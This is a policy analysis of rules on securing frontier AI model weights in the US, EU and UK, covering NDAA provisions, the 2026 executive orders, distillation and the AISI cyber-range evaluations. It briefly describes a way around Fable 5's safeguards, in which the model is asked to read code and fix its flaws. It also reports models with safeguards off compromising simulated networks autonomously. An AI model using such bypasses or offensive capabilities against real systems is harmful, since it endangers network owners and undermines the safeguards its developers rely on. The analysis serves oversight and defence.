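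Protection has to be "proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks" of someone stealing or tampering with the technology. The Pentagon must give priority to the most capable systems that cyber attackers may want most. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to what national security systems have, meaning the government networks used for intelligence and military command. Congress does not mention offensive cyber capability here, but a model's usefulness to an enemy hacker would be an obvious part of the risk from theft.

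The Secretary must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which could weaken the requirements. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) quotes a Pentagon strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But Kraus writes that the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree on cybersecurity, so the department may carry out this section more willingly than others.

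Section 1513 imposes no new requirements on developers until the Pentagon completes the framework and changes its contracts. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the requirements will probably become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, an existing scheme for assessing defence contractors. The act sets no deadline for finishing the framework. It required only a progress report to the defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. Section 1512 concerns the Pentagon's own AI security policy, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* gives 31 August 2026 as the deadline for a report on threats and cybersecurity measures.

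### The security playbook

Section 6601 began as a more ambitious bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which two Republican and two Democratic members of the U.S. House introduced on 11 June 2025. The bill would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft.

The bill covered AI with critical capabilities that the NSA director determines would pose "a grave national security threat if acquired or stolen". Its examples included systems that match or exceed human experts in cyber offence, and its definition of technology theft included taking model weights. A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks alone could therefore have brought its weights within the playbook's scope.

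The NSA would have had to find weaknesses at developers and data centres and identify which information would most help a thief. It would also have had to state what levels of security, if any, would need substantial government involvement, and describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government facility. An initial report would have been due within 90 days and a final one within 270. The playbook would have contained only advice, and the bill barred anyone from treating the passage on government involvement as authority to regulate.

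A Senate version followed on 19 November. AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) shows that it kept cyber offence in the definition and required guidance on protecting "model weights or other competitively sensitive model artifacts". The words "competitively sensitive" add a commercial reason for protection to the security one. The senators dropped the hypothetical government project and allowed a year for the final report.

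Congress enacted a much more limited text a month later. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. It sets no deadline and does not mention weights or offensive cyber capability. The agency must also identify parts of the AI supply chain that would help adversaries make progress on advanced AI or let them compromise AI systems. The reason for protection has therefore shifted from the danger of particular capabilities towards the American lead and the risk of sabotage.

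There is little public sign of the section 6601 guidance. The NSA centre named in the House bill has been renamed, and its page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, lists theft among the threats it works against but does not mention the guidance. In March 2026 the agency published advice on the AI supply chain. According to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, that advice concerns vulnerabilities that data, models and other components can introduce, which is a different problem from theft of a developer's weights. The September 2026 advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI deals with distillation. The NSA may have given developers classified guidance, which section 6601 allows.

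Developers have no federal duty to secure model weights. On 6 December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal American companies' work on the mathematics behind encryption, and noted that the companies still secure and police themselves. A week earlier, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) had argued that Washington should treat AI companies' security as a national responsibility, not a private business decision.

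### Two developers under the same laws

Two hypothetical large developers each have a closed model that was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and can write working exploits. No open model is as capable. The developer with strong security keeps its weights in a few central places, lets 20 people copy them and pays outsiders to test its defences. At the developer with weak security, 400 employees can copy the weights to their laptops, and nobody tracks the copies.

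The strong developer should have little trouble with any of these laws if it keeps its promises. For the weak one, much depends on whether it is candid:

| Text | If the weak developer describes its security accurately | If it claims to match the strong developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, if it has signed | It falls short of the listed measures | It falls short and has misled the Commission |
| California and New York laws | It probably complies | It breaks its own framework |
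| Illinois law, from 2028 | It probably complies | It breaks its own framework, and an auditor should notice |
| Section 1513, once in contracts | It probably fails if it supplies the Pentagon | It probably fails if it supplies the Pentagon |
| Section 6601 | It has no duty to follow the guidance | It has no duty to follow the guidance |

Only the EU code and the future Pentagon rules can treat the two companies differently based on how well they protect their weights. If the company with weak security had not signed the code, the AI Act would still require it to show the Commission that its protection was adequate, which would be hard with 400 uncontrolled routes to the weights.

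In California, readers might not notice any difference between the two frameworks, because both companies could write that they use encryption, access controls and monitoring, and redact the number of people with access. If the developer with weaker security made a false promise, the state would probably learn of it only from an employee or after a breach. The California and Illinois laws protect certain employees who report violations, but New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. The Illinois protections cover only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, so a software engineer with an unnecessary copy of the weights might have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

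Suppose an employee of the weak developer sells a copy of the weights to a foreign intelligence service, which quietly uses it to look for flaws in American networks. If the company discovers the sale, the European code gives it five days to report the loss, but the California and Illinois provisions on stolen weights don't require a report until someone is hurt.

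## The US orders of June 2026

President Trump signed two directives on advanced AI in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, set up voluntary federal tests for models with strong cyber capability. NSPM-11, signed on 5 June, replaced Biden's NSM-25 and directed defence and intelligence agencies to offer AI companies help with security. Both directives left developers free to decide how well to guard their model weights.

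### Claude Mythos and opinion in Washington

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. The company gave selected firms and government agencies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* reports the early results. Mozilla fixed more than 400 security bugs in Firefox in April alone. In roughly two months, about 50 companies found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, a fifth of them serious, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than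 human testers.

The restricted release also made the weights more attractive to steal. Because only vetted organisations may use the model, a foreign intelligence service that wants access has to steal the weights, break into a partner that has access, or wait for another developer to match the model.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model a "step function change" and summoned the heads of the largest banks on the day the company announced it, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. Bessent and Vice President JD Vance had already questioned the chief executives of AI companies about the security of their models. The Treasury had played little part in AI policy until then, but it is responsible for protecting the financial system, which runs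 on software that Mythos might be able to break into.

The White House Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led the drafting of an executive order, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles reportedly pushed for a voluntary approach. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) relayed a report that the cyber office had briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on 19 May, and that Trump might sign the order within days. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly intervened to delay it. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) notes that the order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May.

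In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) cites Mythos as a reason for the change, along with evidence of AI models circumventing their guardrails and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. That dispute explains much of NSPM-11, in which Trump told agencies to make sure that no supplier could switch off a system the armed forces depended on. The concern about Mythos is clearer in the executive order.

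### Senator Warner's account

On 11 June, after Trump had signed both directives, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, named General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, as his source. Warner was arguing for compulsory tests of advanced models before release.

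An unnamed US official gave a more limited account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested highly sensitive systems together and that Mythos had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

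Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later said it would be a mistake to take the remark literally. In Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, he suggests the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. The testers may, for example, have started from inside the network. Without knowing where they started or how many of the flaws they went on to exploit, outsiders can't tell how much a thief with the same model could do to a classified system.

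More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives thought the government was overestimating Mythos. In a letter reported by the Associated Press, they called the models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. They wanted the administration to lift an export order that had cut off their access, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But they also had more practical experience with such tools than most officials.

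Even if the letter is right, its implications for weight security depend on which other models match Mythos. Stealing Mythos gains attackers little if they can download an equally capable model, but if its equals are closed models from other American companies, those weights need protection too. The Kimi K3 tests, published a month later, suggest that Mythos's equals at the hardest exploit work were closed American models.

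### Executive Order 14409

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals first with repairing flaws. Section 2 gave agencies 30 days to prioritise the defence of federal and military systems. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its members would coordinate their searches for vulnerabilities, check the results and decide which repairs to distribute first. This arrangement uses the time that defenders gain while few people have access to a leading model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

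Section 3 concerns the models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
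3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order precede a model's release to trusted partners, though the Associated Press described them as a period before public release. A review tied to public release might never have begun for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners.

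Cyber capability is the formal trigger for the first time in an American measure. Biden's 2023 order used the amount of computation in training as its test until the Commerce Department chose a better one, and his export rule used the same threshold. The new test measures the danger much more directly. It could cover a small model with exceptional hacking skills and leave out a huge one without them. It would also leave out a model that could help an amateur make a toxin but could not write exploits. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that because the threshold is classified, the government can widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

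Yet the order never mentions weights. It refers to theft only once, in the statement of policy, where Trump promises to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". This is again the property argument, which does not distinguish a model above the cyber threshold from any other valuable invention.

The order's security conditions apply to the government's access to a model. Officials must observe appropriate requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and the protection of intellectual property. These conditions matter most if the government holds its own copy of the weights. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) explains that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service or running a version inside a government environment. Only the second creates another copy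 of the weights to guard. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

Suppose a developer plans to give a group of banks access to a closed model with hacking skills like those of Mythos on 1 November. The NSA director decides that it is a covered frontier model, and the company gives officials access on 2 October. The officials work under strict rules and log what they do. Meanwhile, 400 of the developer's employees can copy the weights to their laptops. The government now has evidence that theft of this model would be dangerous, but the order does not instruct it to ask how the company stores the weights.

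A designation is more likely to widen access to a model than to make the storage of its weights more secure. Section 2 requires the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organizations could use a model without holding its weights, so wider access need not increase the risk of theft, but each new user adds accounts that an attacker could take over.

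### The export order of 12 June

Under Section 3(c), officials cannot use the section to require a licence, clearance or permit for new models, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to deny all foreign nationals access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called this unprecedented. Biden's export rule on model weights would have been a precedent, but it never took effect.

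Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, that other public models such as GPT-5.5 could find them too, and that no developer could make safeguards perfect. The order also cut off parts of the NSA, according to Defense One, and Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Straight Arrow News.

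The order strictly limited use of the models but set no conditions for storing their weights. It barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the models, whereas Biden's rule would have let permanent staff of any nationality work with the weights. The order did not affect an American employee who had a copy of the weights. The lack of storage conditions is hard to justify on cyber grounds. Someone who gets around a safeguard obtains a few forbidden answers until the company blocks the method, whereas someone who steals the weights can remove all the safeguards permanently. A government that would suspend a model because users could get around its safeguards has a much stronger reason to protect the weights from theft.

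### NSPM-11

Trump's main aim in NSPM-11 was to get advanced AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster. The White House's *Fact Sheet* described Biden's NSM-25 as an outdated document that burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the government dependent on single suppliers. NSPM-11 also rescinded NSM-25's provisions on theft, which the *Fact Sheet* had not criticized, and the guidance that agencies had issued under NSM-25.

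The replacement for the provisions on theft is section 4(c). Within 120 days, by 3 October 2026, the Departments of Defense and Energy, ODNI and the NSA had to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's "most cutting-edge AI technologies". The White House text suggests six kinds of help:

- sharing intelligence about threats;
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems;
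- assistance with vetting staff;
- joint research on security that companies cannot do alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive.

This offer is more practical than anything in NSM-25, under which agencies mostly reviewed intelligence priorities and listed weak points in the supply chain. It also matches much of the help that RAND and Egan thought companies would need. Staff vetting may be the most valuable item, because a private company has few ways to find out whether a job applicant works for a foreign intelligence service.

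The agencies must develop partnerships, but the six kinds of help are only suggestions, and a company can decline all of them. Trump set no security level for partners to reach. Like the executive order, NSPM-11 never uses the word "weights", although the phrase about cutting-edge technologies clearly covers them. It also doesn't give AI cyber capability as a reason for protection. Its stated aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over adversaries, the same reason given in NSM-25 and the 2025 action plan.

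NSPM-11 does not refer to covered frontier models, so the classified benchmark does not determine which developers get help first. But the director of the NSA decides which models pass the cyber threshold and helps run the partnerships, so he could still approach the developers of the most dangerous models first. A classified annex, due by 3 September, may include an instruction to do so.

Other parts of the memorandum could increase the number of copies of model weights that need guarding. Trump wanted contracts or "other means" to ensure that no company could disable or degrade an AI system the military relied on. The surest way to do this is to run the model on government machines, which requires a copy of the weights. Agencies also had to start exchanging models across separate secure networks. They had 120 days to write a strategy with baseline security practices for the government's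 own AI, which would protect the government's copies but not the companies' originals.

### Why securing weights does not stop distillation

Section 4(c) names only one threat, "malicious distillation attacks". This is a sign of how much more important the subject had become in Washington since Kratsios's letter to agencies in April. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* presents Chinese distillation as a central concern of the memorandum, but the memorandum's text does not connect distillation to any particular country.

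Distillation requires only a model's answers, which customers receive through the developer's service. Encrypting the weights, keeping them in a guarded building and forbidding employees to copy them would not make distillation less effective.

Limits on outgoing data don't help much either. For a one-terabyte model, RAND's SL4 example of 5% a year, under which copying the whole file would take 20 years, still permits this much text at four bytes per token:

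0.05 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token = 1.25 × 10^10 tokens a year

That is 12.5 billion tokens from a single protected setup. The Chinese companies named in the September advisory drew billions of tokens in total, so a limit that makes stealing the weights infeasible could still let through enough text to distil a model. A developer with many customers would need many such setups, which would raise the total.

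The help offered in NSPM-11 is therefore much more useful against one problem than the other:

| Help under section 4(c) | Against theft of weights | Against distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Identifies groups likely to attack the company | Identifies proxy accounts and the firms behind them |
| Joint testing | Finds ways into the servers | Shows whether the company notices mass querying |
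| Staff vetting | Reduces the risk from insiders | Has little effect |
| Joint research | Could produce safer hardware | Could improve detection of copying |
| Data-centre security | Makes intrusion harder | Has almost no effect |

Controlling who can use a model, and for what, works best against distillation. A company such as Moonshot AI could use data from Fable 5 because Anthropic had put that model on general sale. Collecting answers from Mythos would have been much harder because only vetted partners could query it. But controlling access loses a developer customers, and no company can apply the Glasswing approach to every product. Sharing information about suspicious accounts is cheaper, and the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended it in September.

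If the government's main fear is cyberattack, it should put preventing theft of the weights ahead of preventing distillation. Distillation copies less of a model's ability to write exploits, and safeguards can keep the most dangerous answers out of the data used to train the copy. Trump named only distillation, giving priority to the threat that had the most public evidence and did the most obvious commercial damage.

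### The August framework

The 60-day period for the voluntary testing framework ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the text with a wider group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

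The order makes the benchmark and threshold classified. The framework is not classified, but the White House decided not to publish it, and the companies at the August meeting could not photograph or scan it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that they were relying largely on memory. Semafor reported that officials had promised a public event about the framework later in August. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the text was still unpublished.

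The partly leaked framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models. One person told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. The framework's scope therefore seems less precise than that of the executive order, which uses a measured cyber threshold. The classified benchmark may make the scope clearer to companies that officials choose to brief.

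The leaked terms come closer to a rule on weights than anything else in the 2026 measures. During the review of up to 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, few employees could access it, and detailed logs would show who had used it. It is unclear from public accounts whether this applies to government staff, the developer's staff or both, though the order's wording suggests it covers the government's handling of the model. If the terms also cover the developer, they resemble some of RAND's measures for SL3, but would apply only during the review.

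That month comes late because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. By then, a developer may have been using a model internally for weeks or months, and a thief who stole the weights during that period would gain the biggest lead over everyone else. With earlier testing, the developer would learn sooner how much protection the weights need, though the results might be out of date by the time training ended.

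No public list of participants exists. In August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to frontier companies, but named none of them. Defense One concluded that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating or that any company had submitted a model through it. Companies had already shared models under other arrangements. OpenAI worked closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to a cyber model that month. CAISI had also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

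Two months after the 3 October deadline for the section 4(c) partnerships, no agency appears to have announced one, named a participating company or described the help it had given. Secrecy would be reasonable, since foreign intelligence services could learn from an announcement which defences were changing. In September the agencies shared threat intelligence in a joint advisory on distillation, but they published it for everyone and did not present it as the result of a partnership. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether section 4(c) has made any developer's weights safer.

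### Criticism of the two orders

People who otherwise disagree about regulation complained about the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, who usually opposes such rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's. Another objection was that companies the White House had not briefed might stay out because they did not know what they would be joining.

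The White House official replied that unclassified information need not be broadcast to everyone. A better argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that a published threshold could help a developer keep a model just below it, and a list of covered models would show foreign spies which weights were most worth stealing. Neither point justifies hiding the procedure for submitting a model or the rules for storing it, since the government publishes the security standards for its own cloud suppliers without making their systems easy to breach.

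Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to relying on rules that were both secret and voluntary. The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary scheme could fail if an important developer refused to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or 30 days were too short to find the risks. Supporters can answer that the leading American companies were already cooperating, and that a statute would have taken much longer than the two months between the announcement of Mythos and the order. The export order also gave companies a strong incentive to cooperate, since it showed that the government could take a model off the market overnight. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. This pressure applies to releases, however, so a company that fears a sudden ban will take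 care over its safeguards and its relations with officials but may still neglect an internal server that no official has asked to see.

The NSA's role is also controversial. OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to run the evaluations, and Representative Lori Trahan supported a bill to that effect. The NSA has some of the government's best technical staff, while CISA, a civilian agency, had lost about a third of its workforce in a year. But the NSA has interests of its own. According to Defense One, current and former officials told The New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos to test American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that wants to use a model for spying has good reason to keep its weights from rivals, but it may have less reason to tell the public, or even the developer, exactly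 how dangerous the model is.

Another objection is that a test of cyber capability alone will soon be too narrow. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, expects a similar shock from models that are useful in biology, according to Horizon, though many people doubt it. The order mentions no other capability, so the agencies would have to go beyond it to extend the benchmark. But the narrow test lets the government identify the models whose theft would most help attackers, which Biden's computing thresholds could not do. To use the test for weight security, Trump would only need to add an instruction to ask the developers of those models how they protect the weights.

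## UK threat assessments and guidance, 2023 to 2026

The British government publishes much of what it finds when it tests AI models, whereas the United States classifies its cyber benchmark for them. The British findings became far more serious during 2026, but the government's main requests to developers about model weights date from October 2023 and January 2025, and both are voluntary.

Most of the evidence comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI. The NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, assesses threats and advises organisations on defence. AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests the models. DSIT also issued both requests to developers.

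### The NCSC's assessments

The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, its first assessment of AI-enabled attacks, on 24 January 2024. The assessment covered the next two years and drew on classified intelligence as well as public sources. The NCSC expected AI mainly to improve methods that attackers already used, above all phishing and other deception, where novices had the most to gain. It expected AI to give states minimal help with lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network) and novices none.

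The NCSC said that advanced uses of AI required good training data, money, and expertise in both AI and hacking. It judged that the most capable states were best placed to combine these, and that some might already hold enough malware to train a model to write code that security filters would miss.

By May 2025, the NCSC's main concern had moved from deception to software flaws. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicts that the most significant development will be AI that helps attackers find flaws and write exploits. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten it further. According to Tech Monitor, the minister Pat McFadden presented the report as a declassified intelligence assessment.

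Both assessments use a vocabulary shared by British intelligence analysts, in which each term stands for a range of probability:

| Term | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over two years (2024) |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI will help skilled attackers find and exploit unknown flaws by 2027 (2025) |
| Likely | 55–75% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build similar models and specialised cyber tools (2025) |
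| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same (2025) |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks emerge by 2027 (2025) |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 (2025) |

Neither assessment draws a conclusion about protecting model weights. In 2024 the NCSC excluded threats to AI tools from its assessment. In 2025 it discussed the security of AI systems and warned that developers racing to lead the market might put release dates before security. Its examples were weak encryption of data in transit, poor protection of login details and the collection of too much user data. It was concerned that attackers could use insecure AI systems to get into other systems, and did not discuss anyone copying the model.

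The NCSC's reasoning nevertheless supports protecting weights. If attackers are limited by investment, data and expertise, stealing a frontier model removes much of the need for investment. A state that already has the data and expertise would gain most from the theft. NTIA similarly thought that fine-tuning would most help experienced attackers with plenty of data. In the 2025 assessment, the NCSC expects that attackers who can fine-tune models or build their own will benefit most from using AI to find unknown flaws. They can already fine-tune open-weight models, but they need the weights to fine-tune a closed model without its developer's knowledge.

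### How AISI tests models

AISI has measured AI cyber capability since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

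These exercises test skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion may require dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for models to attack from beginning to end. Testers give a model access to the network, tell it to attack, and record how many steps it completes before it reaches its token limit, which was 100 million for Mythos Preview.

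The first range, The Last Ones, is the 32-step corporate network on which AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to get from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about its ability to attack the equipment.

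Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's report that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished both ranges in May. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete a range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains extended beyond one family of models.

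| Published | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

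AISI also had to keep revising its estimate of the trend. In November 2025 it thought that AI cyber capability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Over a year, the difference is large:

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times, against 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI did not know whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

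### Zero Energy

A weakness of the early ranges was that their designers had deliberately left a way in. Finding a planted route takes skill, but a real network may not contain one. AISI built Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, without a planted route. The abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose designers considered likely threats and had the security design reviewed. The NCSC was consulted on the design.

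AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* adds that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of infrastructure problems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and its fastest attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. The range had taken AISI five months to build, and models solved it the first time it was used.

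Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds. At the usual 95% confidence level, they are consistent with a true success rate as low as:

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%

Even so, an attacker who can afford a second attempt for another $168 would seldom fail on this network.

Three conditions limit what the result shows about real networks:

- **Safeguards.** AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't show what a customer could get them to do.
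- **Defenders.** No security team was watching or responding. AISI says the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network.
- **Starting access.** A configuration error gave the models more access inside the network than AISI had intended, though no login details.

The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC as warning against treating the results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's recommended security standards.

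As in the Kimi K3 tests, the first condition makes the result more relevant to theft. The other two apply equally to a thief, who would still have to get past the victim's defenders when using a stolen model.

The NCSC's May 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 now looks weaker. The NCSC had thought that skilled people would need to stay involved, but in Zero Energy the models carried out the whole attack by themselves. This does not refute the judgement, because nobody tried to stop the attack, which made it easier than a real one.

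KBY Technologies describes the simulated victim as a firm that produces sensitive commercial research. An AI developer fits that description, though its network would be larger and should be better monitored. The result is some evidence that frontier models could help an intruder reach a developer's weights, and of how valuable those weights would be to the intruder.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

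On 21 September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that AI favoured attackers because defenders could not yet use it as freely. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

The NCSC's annual review followed on 3 November. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, predicts that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient and let them work at larger scale, but unlikely to change their goals. *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), in The Straits Times, reported that Britain should prepare for such an attack in that time and that China was probably best equipped to carry one out. The NCSC also published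 a third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thought attackers would probably be using AI by then to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC blamed hacking frameworks, software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This is closer than any simulation to the evidence needed for premise 1 of the case for protecting weights, but none of the attacks required stolen weights. Policing resold accounts would have helped against some of them, and fixing the familiar weaknesses that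 the attackers exploited would have helped against all of them.

The NCSC expects that during 2027 open models will reach the capability AISI saw in Zero Energy. In July, AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, then between March and June 2027 open models would match a closed model released in November 2026. Someone who stole that model's weights in December would be ahead of everyone else for at most half a year. An intelligence service could search many of other countries' networks for flaws in that time, which is too short for a developer to easily rebuild its security.

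### What Britain asks of developers

On 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit, DSIT published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. The paper describes nine areas of safety practice for frontier developers, one of which is "Security controls including securing model weights". The government had asked leading companies to publish their policies in these areas before the summit, and it offered the paper as a non-binding reference.

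The paper treats secure weights as necessary for the safety of an AI system, whereas three months earlier the White House had treated them mainly as the companies' property. Another of the paper's nine areas, responsible capability scaling, involves setting risk thresholds in advance and deciding what precautions each one requires. A developer could set a threshold for hacking ability and require tighter control of the weights once a model reaches it. The Seoul commitments later took a similar approach, and both documents left it to companies to link hacking ability to weight security.

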